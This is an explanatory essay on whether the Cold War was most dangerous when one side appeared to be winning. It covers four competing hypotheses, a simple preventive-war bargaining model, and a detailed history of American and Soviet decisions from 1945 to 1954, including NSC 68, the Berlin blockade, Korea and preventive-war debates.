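# Was the Cold War more dangerous when one side appeared to be winning?

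## What "winning" and "dangerous" mean, and four ways they could be connected

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after they defeated Nazi Germany together in 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The United States led a group of mostly democratic states with market economies, above all the members of NATO, an alliance that twelve countries founded in 1949. The Soviet Union was a one-party communist state with a planned economy. It dominated most of eastern Europe through communist governments it had helped into power, which joined it in the Warsaw Pact in 1955. China became communist in 1949, sided with the Soviet Union for about a decade, and then became its enemy. The superpowers armed and financed opposing sides in wars from Korea to Angola, in which millions of people died. The rivalry is called "cold"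 because the superpowers' own armies never openly fought each other, although Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans over Korea.

The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race throughout the Cold War. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected, and by the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful. At first only aircraft could deliver these weapons, on flights of many hours. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could fly between the two countries in about half an hour, and used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States kept a large nuclear lead through most of the 1960s, but Americans spent the first few years after Sputnik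 worrying about a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The Soviet Union caught up around 1970, and the two countries' combined stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it passed 60,000 warheads.

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the Cold War came closest to catastrophe when one side felt ahead, when it felt it was losing ground, or when neither could tell. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what "winning" and "dangerous" mean, because a country can be ahead in one respect and behind in another, and nobody can directly observe the chance of a war that did not happen.

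### Ahead by which measure?

Most arguments about who was winning use one of four measures: arsenals, the economy, allies, or prestige, meaning how far other governments deferred to a country and expected it to succeed. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, divide rivalry into five kinds: political and diplomatic, ideological, informational, military, and economic. Soviet officials tried to combine military, economic, political, and ideological strength into one overall balance, which they called the correlation of forces.

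In 1975, which side appeared to be winning depended on the measure. The Soviet Union had roughly 1,500 long-range missiles on land and the United States had 1,054, but American missiles and bombers together carried far more warheads. The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one, and most of the world's other rich economies belonged to American allies, while the Soviet Union had lost China as an ally. But in April the North Vietnamese army, with Soviet weapons, took Saigon, and the United States appeared to be losing in prestige. The measures also conflicted in the autumn of 1957, when the Soviet Union had a satellite in orbit but American bombers could have reached Soviet cities in far greater numbers than Soviet bombers could have reached American ones.

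Such mismatches arise partly because a government cannot spend its whole economy. Gideon Rose's *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998) reviews books on how power turns into policy. In one of them, Fareed Zakaria distinguishes national power from state power, which is the portion of a country's resources that its government can extract and direct. Soviet leaders matched the American arsenal with a smaller economy by devoting a much larger share of it to weapons.

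Leaders acted on the perceived balance, meaning who they believed was stronger or gaining, and this could differ from what the figures later showed. Joseph Stalin's 1939 pact with Adolf Hitler is an example. Rose reports Randall Schweller's argument that Stalin counted France and Britain as a third great military force in Europe, expected a long war of attrition in the west, and so saw no need to oppose Germany. France then fell in six weeks. Such beliefs also tend to change suddenly. Zakaria and Thomas Christensen, whom Rose also discusses, both found that single events such as wars and crises make leaders aware of trends that have been under way for years. Officials also often argue over familiar numbers. Aaron Friedberg found that British officials around 1900, trying to work out whether their country was in decline, relied on simple indicators that were easy to grasp but not always relevant.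 Fifty years later, missile counts appealed to officials because they were similarly easy to grasp.

### Judging danger when the war never came

"Dangerous" here refers to the chance of a war between the superpowers, above all a nuclear one. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan count only where they might have drawn the superpowers into fighting each other. This definition is narrow, and someone who lived in one of those countries could fairly object to it.

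The absence of a nuclear war is consistent with both a fairly safe Cold War and a very dangerous one that ended luckily. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1 percent a year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the Soviet collapse in 1991, the chance of avoiding one for all 42 years would have been about 66 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would still have been about 12 percent.

That leaves indirect evidence. The most visible kind is crises, confrontations in which leaders saw a raised chance of war and had limited time to decide. Alerts, when forces moved to a higher state of readiness, are documented, but a government may order one as a signal, with no intention of fighting. Near-launches, in which a false warning or a misjudgement brought someone close to firing, are the closest to what we want to measure, but they usually became known only decades later, and nobody knows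 how many remain secret.

Leaders, like anyone else, can only guess at the odds of nuclear war. McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, points out that it has no real precedent, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. McDermott also describes the availability bias, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People in the United States, for instance, tend to think murder is more common than suicide because it gets more news coverage. The same bias probably makes televised showdowns more prominent in the history of the Cold War than a computer fault that a handful of officers saw in a bunker.

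The level of danger could also differ from the level of fear. One side could dread an attack while the other did not know it was causing alarm. In that case, the frightened side's records are a better guide to the danger than its opponent's calm.

### Four hypotheses

The link between standing and danger could take at least four forms.

1. The boldness hypothesis: the side that believes it is ahead presses its advantage and takes risks that it would otherwise avoid.
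2. The decline hypothesis: the side that believes it is losing ground gambles to recover, or strikes while it still can.
3. The disputed-balance hypothesis: danger peaks when the balance is shifting or when the two sides read it differently, whoever is ahead.
4. The accident hypothesis: danger comes mostly from false alarms, technical faults and misjudgement, and has little to do with who is winning.

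More than one of these connections can be true of a single crisis. But they differ on who makes the dangerous move and when, so they can be tested against actual episodes.

The boldness hypothesis starts from an old observation that states' aims grow with their means. In Rose's survey, Robert Gilpin describes a state that becomes richer and stronger as choosing a larger bundle of goals, much as a consumer would. Zakaria examined dozens of opportunities for American expansion in the late nineteenth century and found that the country usually pulled back when it faced real threats and expanded when it was secure. The historian Melvyn Leffler found a similar pattern in the first years of the Cold War, when American officials worried less about an immediate Soviet attack than about future challenges to a very wide set of interests. They defined those interests so widely partly because they had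 the strength to do so.

Ambition alone is not enough to cause a nuclear war. A lead is dangerous only if the stronger side pushes and the weaker side resists. If the weaker side gives way early, a lopsided balance may be unjust but still peaceful.

Whether a nuclear lead could make a country bold depends on what its opponent could do after being attacked. Nuclear superiority means having a larger or more capable nuclear arsenal than the opponent. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker in return. When both sides have that capability, each can deter the other from attacking. Compellence is harder than deterrence because it means using threats to make an opponent change something it is already doing. Some strategists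 hold that superiority helps even with compellence, because a leader whose country would lose fewer cities can let a confrontation run longer, and the other leader knows it. Skeptics answer that a leader who stands to lose ten cities behaves much like one who stands to lose fifty. Once the superpowers reached parity, or rough equality of nuclear forces, neither had such an advantage to exploit. If boldness was the main source of danger, the United States should have taken the worst risks, mostly in the years when its lead was widest.

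### The strong state that expects to fall

The best-known version of the decline hypothesis also holds that the stronger side is the more dangerous one, but for the opposite reason. In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland (2013, first published in 2000) argues that the state most likely to start a major war, or to take steps that risk one, is a dominant military power that expects a steep decline and sees no way to stop it. Only a leader that sees a rival catching up has both the ability to fight and a reason to do it soon. A weak state lacks the means to win, a rising state improves its position by waiting, and a strong state that expects to stay strong has little to gain from a gamble.

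A country has the most to fear from decline when it has the best military but less industry, land and population than its rival, because the rival can later turn those resources into military power. One of Copeland's central cases is Germany facing Russia before 1914. When there are only two great powers, even a state that is nearly equal to its rival might consider war, because no third power could attack the exhausted winner. Copeland also applies the theory to the Cold War, where the claim is mainly that a superpower that fears decline takes a harder line and accepts a greater risk of events getting out of control. The later books extend the approach to trade, and Responsible Statecraft discusses them under Copeland's label, "dynamic realism".

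There are good reasons to doubt this argument. It needs large and rapid economic shifts, which Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* are exceedingly rare. They also quote A. F. K. Organski, an early theorist of power transitions, who observed that preponderant nations dominated their neighbors but did not start the major wars of the twentieth century: "That role has fallen almost without exception to the weaker side." Copeland and Organski may partly be describing the same countries. Germany in 1914 had a superb army but was weaker than the coalition it ended up fighting, so whether it was the stronger side depends on whether one compares the armies in the field or all the resources each side could eventually use.

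Friedberg's British officials fit Copeland's theory less well. Britain really was in relative decline, and in Rose's summary they reacted haphazardly, with policies that ignored some weaknesses and concealed others. Leaders who cannot agree that they are in decline will not go to war to prevent it. Lynch and Hoffman, however, report that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 included a direct clash between great powers. Almost all of those transitions predate nuclear weapons, so they are limited as evidence about 1962 or 1983.

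A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, perhaps years later, and a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces both to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. In the preemptive case, the shift comes from the advantage of striking first, since a state that waits may lose half its missiles within hours.

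### The arithmetic of preventive war

In a small model, we can work out exactly when a declining state would choose war. Two states, A and B, divide something of value, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. A is declining and B is rising. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability pH (for "high"), and the winner keeps everything in both periods. If they fight in the second period, A wins only with probability pL (for "low"). War lowers A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. Such models usually treat war as a lottery, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, and the probabilities can be read either as each side's chance of winning everything or as the share it ends up with.

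For A, fighting at once is worth 2pH − cA: a chance pH of getting a prize worth 2, less the cost. Next comes the best that A could get from peace. In the first period B might concede everything, which is worth 1. In the second period B could fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so B will accept nothing less than that, and the most A can keep is the remainder, pL + cB. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + pL + cB to A. War is the better choice for A when

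2pH − cA > 1 + pL + cB,

or, after rearranging,

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning now and a 20 percent chance later, and the two sides' combined losses from the war are 0.3. The left side is then 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.3, which is more than 1, so A attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal to this war. If they split the costs evenly, at 0.15 each, fighting is worth 1.65 to A and only 0.05 to B. A peace that gave A 1.75 over the two periods and left B with 0.25 would be better for both. But A can collect at most 1 in the first period, so B would have to hand over 0.75 in the second, when B is strong and could expect 0.65 from fighting. B would have no reason to keep that promise, and A knows it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would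 like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both can see that the rising state will later prefer to break it.

| A's chance now (pH) | A's chance later (pL) | Combined costs | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Peace |
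| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Peace |

The second row has a gentler decline, and peace holds. In the third row, A starts with even odds, and peace holds however steep the decline, because the left side cannot exceed 1 when pH is one half or less. In this model, only a state that is currently favored to win can prefer preventive war, which is a simplified version of Copeland's claim.

The last row represents the nuclear age. If retaliation raises the combined costs to 1.2, the left side drops to 0.4 and A stays at peace, even with the odds that led to war in the first row. Once combined costs reach 1, no odds will produce a war. This is the formal argument that second-strike capability made the Cold War safer than earlier rivalries. That safety could fail if a leader believed a first strike would disarm the opponent, because the leader would then put cA much lower and might choose war, as in the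 first row.

### What the model leaves out

The peaceful result in the last row depends on the generous assumption that A will still get the best available terms after its decline. If B can dictate terms in the second period instead, that period is worth nothing to A, because with costs of 0.6 for each side A would rather give up everything than fight a war it would probably lose. The best peace is then worth 1 in total to A, while fighting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so A attacks. High costs therefore keep the peace only if the declining side trusts that they will also keep restraining its rival, and a government that expects nuclear blackmail once it has fallen behind does not trust this.

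The simple version weights both periods equally, but the models in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides include a discount factor, which lowers the value of later payoffs. In the example with costs of 0.3, a government that values the next period half as much as the present one still narrowly prefers to fight, but one that values it only 40% as much waits. Elected leaders with short horizons may therefore be less prone to preventive war than a calculation about the next twenty years would suggest.

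A rising state might also agree to rise less. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a state in B's position would not calm its rival by reducing its own expected future power, and notes that states often do something similar when they set up demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs. The model treats pL as fixed, but Cold War arms control was partly a negotiation over it. The model also assumes that peace costs nothing, whereas peace during the Cold War required enormous arsenals. *War as a Commitment Problem* identifies the cost of maintaining peace as a separate route to war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack indefinitely with the expected cost of removing the threat permanently.

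The model also leaves out two things that matter more for the Cold War. It assumes that both sides know pH and pL and agree on them. It also assumes that they choose only whether to fight, whereas actual leaders mostly chose among actions that raised or lowered the chance of a war none of them wanted.

### Why a losing side might gamble

In the model, State A gives equal weight to a gain and a loss of the same size, but people generally do not. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family at the time, and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure 3,000, although the gamble was worth more on average. When the same sums were losses, more than nine in ten risked losing 4,000 for a chance of losing nothing, rather than accept a sure loss of 3,000.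 Researchers have since repeated the original choices with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found nearly all the same patterns, though they were usually weaker.

McDermott applies Kahneman and Tversky's account, called prospect theory, to foreign policy. In McDermott's view, leaders tend to be cautious when they see themselves in a good position and to take more risk when they see themselves in a bad one. The same president may therefore be careful one year and reckless the next because the situation has changed, without any change of character. One of McDermott's examples is the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, which the president ordered when things were going badly, even though it was unlikely to succeed.

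Prospect theory broadens the decline hypothesis considerably. Copeland's argument covers only a state strong enough to win today, while prospect theory applies equally to a state that is already behind, has poor odds, and still prefers a gamble to a certain loss. The same preference also makes a crisis harder to end, because each side may see a concession as a loss and take extra risks to avoid it.

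It is hard to know what counts as a loss, because people measure gains and losses from a reference point that depends partly on how they frame the choice. Given the same facts, an American official in 1950 could think "we are ahead" and be careful, or "we are losing our lead" and be willing to gamble. A historian who already knows that a leader took a risk can nearly always find a loss that the leader might have had in mind, so the theory can be tested fairly only where documents from before the decision show how the leader saw the situation. Findings about students choosing between sums of money also may not apply to a cabinet choosing between a blockade and an air strike.

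### A balance that the two sides read differently

William Wohlforth's *The Elusive Balance* (1993) drops the assumption that both sides know the odds. Wohlforth studied how Soviet and American leaders perceived power between 1945 and 1989, and concluded that the Cold War was fundamentally a long dispute over how much power each side had and how much influence that power entitled it to. The Second World War had destroyed Germany and Japan as great powers but left unclear how the winners ranked. Soviet leaders wanted influence abroad and deference to match the strength they believed they had. American leaders thought their own strength was greater and more varied, and refused to grant the Soviets what they wanted.

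Rose describes a cycle that Wohlforth found recurring from the 1940s to the 1980s. First, something happens that both sides publicly treat as a shift in power. Soviet leaders then push for more prestige, and the early results encourage them. Sharp crises follow and reveal that the two governments had drawn different political conclusions from the same shift. Neither is willing to settle the matter by war, so the crises end in stalemate and tension eases until the next apparent shift. Wohlforth also concedes that no index of power, or combination of indices, would have let an observer predict these perceptions. Military rank and prestige could stay mismatched for years.

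Wohlforth's later article, *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), gives a more general reason to expect trouble from a close balance. People care about rank for its own sake, not only for the safety or money it brings. When major powers are evenly matched, their ranking is ambiguous, which leads to dissatisfaction and clashes, while a steep and obvious hierarchy gives them less to fight about.

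Other realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, have argued almost the reverse, that rough military equality between just two powers helped keep Europe at peace after 1945 because neither could expect to win. The two positions could both be right, since equality might make full-scale war less attractive but quarrels over rank more frequent, and each quarrel carries some chance of escalating. The difference between Wohlforth and Copeland is easier to check. If Copeland is right, the dangerous party is a leading state that foresees its own decline, even when everyone agrees on the balance of power. Wohlforth's argument implies that crises should follow events that the two capitals interpreted differently, and should fade when both accept that neither is ahead.

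### Accidents, and whether they are independent of standing

The accident hypothesis holds that tens of thousands of warheads, warning times of minutes, and fallible people and machines were enough to make the Cold War dangerous, regardless of either side's ambitions or fears. American warning systems produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, as did a Soviet system in 1983, and none of the three began with someone deciding to take a risk. If the hypothesis is right, the danger should have depended on technical factors, such as how many weapons were ready to fire and how much time officers had to check a signal. Both got worse for reasons that had little to do with which side was ahead in any given year.

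But a false alarm becomes a war only if somebody believes it, and belief depends on what the person at the screen already expects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and never misses a real attack. If officers think the chance of an attack today is one in a million, the odds are about a thousand to one that an alarm is false. If their leaders have persuaded them that the chance is one in a hundred, the odds are about ten to one that the same alarm is real. So a record of faults spread evenly over calm and tense years would show only that machines fail at random. To separate the accident hypothesis from the others, one has to look at what the people on duty and their leaders believed about the other side's intentions when the fault occurred.

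## 1945 to 1954: the United States was ahead and expected to lose its lead

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1954 it still had roughly eleven times as many as the Soviet Union. The war had left American factories intact and had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. The boldness hypothesis predicts that the United States would act recklessly in these years. Some American officers and officials did propose starting a war, a few of them in public. They usually argued that the United States should attack because it would soon be weaker, and seldom that it should attack because it was strong.

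### A monopoly with very few bombs

The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

| Year | American warheads | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimate) | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
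|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 | 10 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 | 11 |

The US government kept many of its own figures secret until 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). Other tables use higher estimates. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner), for example, puts the American total for 1950 at 369. CNDP gives the same American total, so its Soviet figures probably also have a wide margin of error. The United States would still be ahead after any plausible correction.

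Between 1950 and 1954 the American lead grew from about 290 warheads to about 1,550, while the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from about sixty to one to about eleven to one. The larger lead could have reassured officials, but most worried about how many Soviet bombs might reach American cities, a number that had been zero and could now only rise.

The monopoly was also much weaker than it looked. When David Lilienthal, the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, inspected the Los Alamos laboratory in January 1947, he found one bomb that would probably have worked. President Harry Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until that April. A team of 39 people needed two days to assemble a bomb, and in 1948 only about thirty American bombers could carry one. Those bombers needed bases in places such as Britain to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay,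 the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an airfield in Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that American planners nevertheless put an early atomic air offensive at the center of every war plan of the period. They saw the bomb as a more powerful way to do what bombers had done to Germany and Japan, and chose similar targets, such as oil, transport and ball-bearing plants. In one 1948 plan they considered targeting the Soviet population directly, but decided against it because they did not know whether killing civilians would break a country's will.

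In May 1949 a committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, on what bombing seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It estimated that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. By Gentile's account, the committee expected little effect on the Soviet public's will to fight and thought the bombing might even unite people behind their government. It still saw a use for the attacks because it thought nothing else could do serious damage quickly.

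The Joint Chiefs wrote this finding into their next emergency war plan, approved in December 1949. They expected Soviet armies to overrun western Europe while American bombers attacked Soviet cities, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Americans and British would try to hold Britain and North Africa, and then have to fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. The fragmentary evidence available suggests that Soviet planners imagined a very similar war. An American preventive war in 1949 would therefore probably have begun with the loss of the countries that the United States had just promised to defend.

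### Did the monopoly restrain Stalin over Berlin?

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The western powers supplied more than two million people by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Europe, the same type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, but Holloway notes that these could not carry atomic bombs.

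Stalin gained almost nothing from the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces could have closed the air routes as well as the land routes, but they never tried to shoot down the transport planes. The strategist Bernard Brodie took this as evidence that Soviet leaders were reluctant to push too hard. The American atomic monopoly may have been part of the reason, but a country that had just lost 27 million people had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States.

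The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin. Holloway's explanation is that the bomb made Stalin more careful about war but also less willing to compromise, because he thought concessions would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin had adopted this policy, which he called "tenacity and steadfastness", in 1945, when American negotiators were hoping the bomb would make him more pliable. So the monopoly probably limited how far the Berlin crisis went, while making such crises somewhat more likely.

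Truman did not press his advantage either. Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy down the road to Berlin, but Truman chose the airlift. The atomic monopoly made American leaders bolder mainly in the promises they made. Holloway argues that it gave them the confidence to commit to defending western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

### The wasting asset

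The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead after the Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 a "wasting asset", an accounting term for property that loses value over time, such as a mine. The owner of one has a reason to use it soon. Trachtenberg was surprised to find this reasoning at high levels of the American government between 1949 and 1954. In a roundtable by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), the political scientist Richard Betts praises him for admitting that the research had overturned his earlier belief about how common preventive-war motives were.

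*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel 1990), the other main study of the subject, covers a longer period, from 1945 to 1955. There is a good case for the earlier starting date, because American officers were already raising the idea of preventive war before the Soviet test. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, urged the government to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". Gentile reports that the Joint Chiefs sent these findings to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, and noted that a turn toward preventive war was a political decision for the president. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, suggested a law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally follows an attack, so the choice of word suggests that Forrestal knew the policy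 would sound aggressive without it.

These people's proposals are often ambiguous. Gentile uses "preventive war" for plans to strike a country that appeared to be preparing an attack, which is closer to preemption. Betts criticizes Trachtenberg for giving too little weight to the distinction between preventive and preemptive attack, and considers preemption much easier to justify. Much of the military writing from the late 1940s is about avoiding another Pearl Harbor, and only some of it recommends attacking a Soviet Union that was years away from being able to strike.

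After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of national strategy. This led to *NSC 68* (1950), a secret National Security Council paper drafted largely by Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department. *NSC 68* included an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. Nitze and his colleagues assumed that about half of the 200 would reach their targets. Because they thought 100 bombs would seriously damage the United States, they considered 1954 the year of greatest danger.

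NSC 68's estimate of 200 bombs was only moderately too high, if CNDP's figure of 150 is right. NSC 68 was further off on aircraft. It said that the Soviet Union already had more than enough bombers to deliver its bombs, but in the early 1950s those bombers could have reached most American cities only on one-way flights.

NSC 68 listed four possible courses: continuing current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. Nitze and his colleagues rejected war and recommended the build-up. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, disagrees with the many readers who have taken this for a defensive strategy of containment, and the text supports him. The paper called for a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion" that would make the Soviet Union withdraw from territory it already dominated. The United States would build such a large advantage that it could push the Soviets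 back without fighting. This strategy, known as compellence, carried its own danger, since the Soviets might have refused to withdraw. Nitze accepted that danger, and in 1954 he was still arguing for "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement.

NSC 68 had not been formally approved when the Korean War began in June 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The war made NSC 68's spending plans politically possible, and requests for military spending rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951. But new weapons took about two years to arrive, and by then, Trachtenberg points out, Truman was about to leave office.

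### The secretary and the general

People were already discussing preventive war publicly by then. In March 1950 the U.S. Naval Institute published an article complaining that some airmen wanted to use the American atomic advantage while it lasted. The Navy and the Air Force were fighting over budgets at the time, so the article is not a neutral source. Support for the idea was not limited to airmen, since Gentile quotes a Navy admiral, Ralph Ofstie, who advocated a heavily nuclear preventive war in a classified memorandum.

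On August 25, 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech at once. A few days later Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman said in a September 1 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

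The Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post. Matthews stayed in office until the following summer and then became ambassador to Ireland. According to Gentile, Anderson's offense was to challenge official policy in public and frighten people. He had been teaching officers much the same doctrine since 1947, arguing that no defense could stop most of an enemy's bombers, so destroying them on the ground was a defensive act. The Air Force tolerated this argument in a classroom for three years, which suggests that many officers found it respectable, but doesn't show that they planned to act on it.

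### Why Stalin approved an attack while he was behind

North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had wanted to invade the South for some time. On September 24, 1949, less than four weeks after the Soviet atomic test, the Soviet leadership told Kim not to. On January 30, 1950, Stalin let him know he was now willing to help.

The communist victory in the Chinese civil war explains this change better than the Soviet bomb does. When Kim visited Moscow in the spring of 1950, Stalin told him that the Chinese could now pay more attention to Korea. Holloway points out that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third only in late December. A Soviet summary of the talks with Kim does mention the bomb as one of the reasons why Stalin expected the Americans to stay out. He also had other reasons to expect this, since American combat troops had left South Korea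 in 1949 and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left the country outside the line he said the United States would defend in Asia, which he described in January 1950.

Stalin was far behind in weapons and wealth, but the past year had gone very well for him. This fits poorly with the boldness hypothesis if boldness requires being ahead, and with the decline hypothesis because Stalin was not losing ground. It fits Wohlforth's cycle much better. Both governments saw the communist victory in China and the Soviet test as a shift in power, but they drew opposite conclusions. Stalin inferred that the Americans would not defend South Korea. Truman and his advisers, already worried about losing ground, treated the invasion as a test they had to pass.

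The United States made the most dangerous decision of the Korean War while it was winning. In September 1950 American forces landed behind the North Korean army and routed it. Truman then let them continue north toward the Chinese border, hoping to unify Korea. This attempt to eliminate a communist state is hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg's claim that the United States in practice never tried to do more than defend the status quo in these years. It is the clearest case of American boldness in the period, and it depended more on battlefield success than on the atomic stockpile.

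As the Americans advanced, Stalin urged Mao Zedong to fight them. He wrote that the United States was not ready for a big war, and that the Soviet Union and China together were stronger than the United States and Britain. If a world war was inevitable, he added, it was better to fight it now than in a few years, when Japan would have recovered as an American ally. Anderson had been teaching the same preventive-war reasoning in Alabama, but Stalin's side had far fewer bombs. It is hard to know how seriously Stalin meant it, because he was trying to persuade Mao to send the troops. When it briefly seemed that Mao would refuse, Stalin told Kim to prepare to withdraw from Korea, apparently preferring to lose North Korea rather than fight the United States for it.

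China entered the war that autumn and drove the Americans south. On November 30 Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, might use atomic bombs at his own discretion. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance. In April 1951 Truman sent atomic bombs to the Pacific island of Guam, the first to leave the United States since 1945, in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Holloway concludes that Truman never seriously considered using atomic bombs in Korea. American officials who studied the question found few good targets there and feared that attacking bases or cities in China would widen the war. The winter of 1950 to 1951 was probably the most dangerous time of the period, but the danger was that a limited war would grow.

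### Eisenhower and the price of waiting

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had about a thousand warheads, and he had fewer inhibitions than Truman about using them. He told his advisers in February that they should consider tactical atomic weapons in Korea, and in March he said the taboo on atomic weapons would have to go. He later claimed that his threats had produced the armistice of July 1953, but Holloway thinks Stalin's death in March mattered more.

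In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested an early kind of hydrogen bomb. Less than a month later Eisenhower wrote in a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to stay ready for instant retaliation indefinitely, the cost would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. The government would then, he wrote, have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start the war at "the most propitious moment". Eisenhower was worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, which *War as a Commitment Problem* identifies as a separate cause of war.

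Eisenhower responded in October 1953 with the "New Look", a policy that made deterrence cheaper by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on armies. He also dropped the idea of a single year of greatest danger and told the country to prepare for a long contest. This removed much of the case for preventive war, because there was no longer a deadline to act before. But relying more on nuclear weapons also meant that a small war in Europe could turn nuclear more quickly.

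Preventive war came up once more in 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real threat. Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. Rauch observes in *Learning From Ike* that a later politician's own party would have accused him of defeatism for speaking so categorically. At the end of the year, an official policy paper stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

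### Why no president chose it

An essay carried by Bunk gives a moral explanation: the leading figures in Cold War foreign policy considered preventive war fundamentally un-American. There is plenty of evidence for this. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, and NSC 68 said that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans even if they rallied behind it. Leaders who had destroyed two cities and were planning to bomb seventy may have given this objection little weight. But supporters of preventive war took it seriously enough that the Bikini board and Anderson both tried to redefine aggression so that an American first strike would not count as one.

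The United States also had practical reasons to consider its allies. Its bombers needed British bases, and a war would have led to a Soviet occupation of western Europe. A careless answer at a press conference had been enough to alarm western European governments and prompt Attlee's sudden trip, which suggests how they might have reacted to a deliberate attack.

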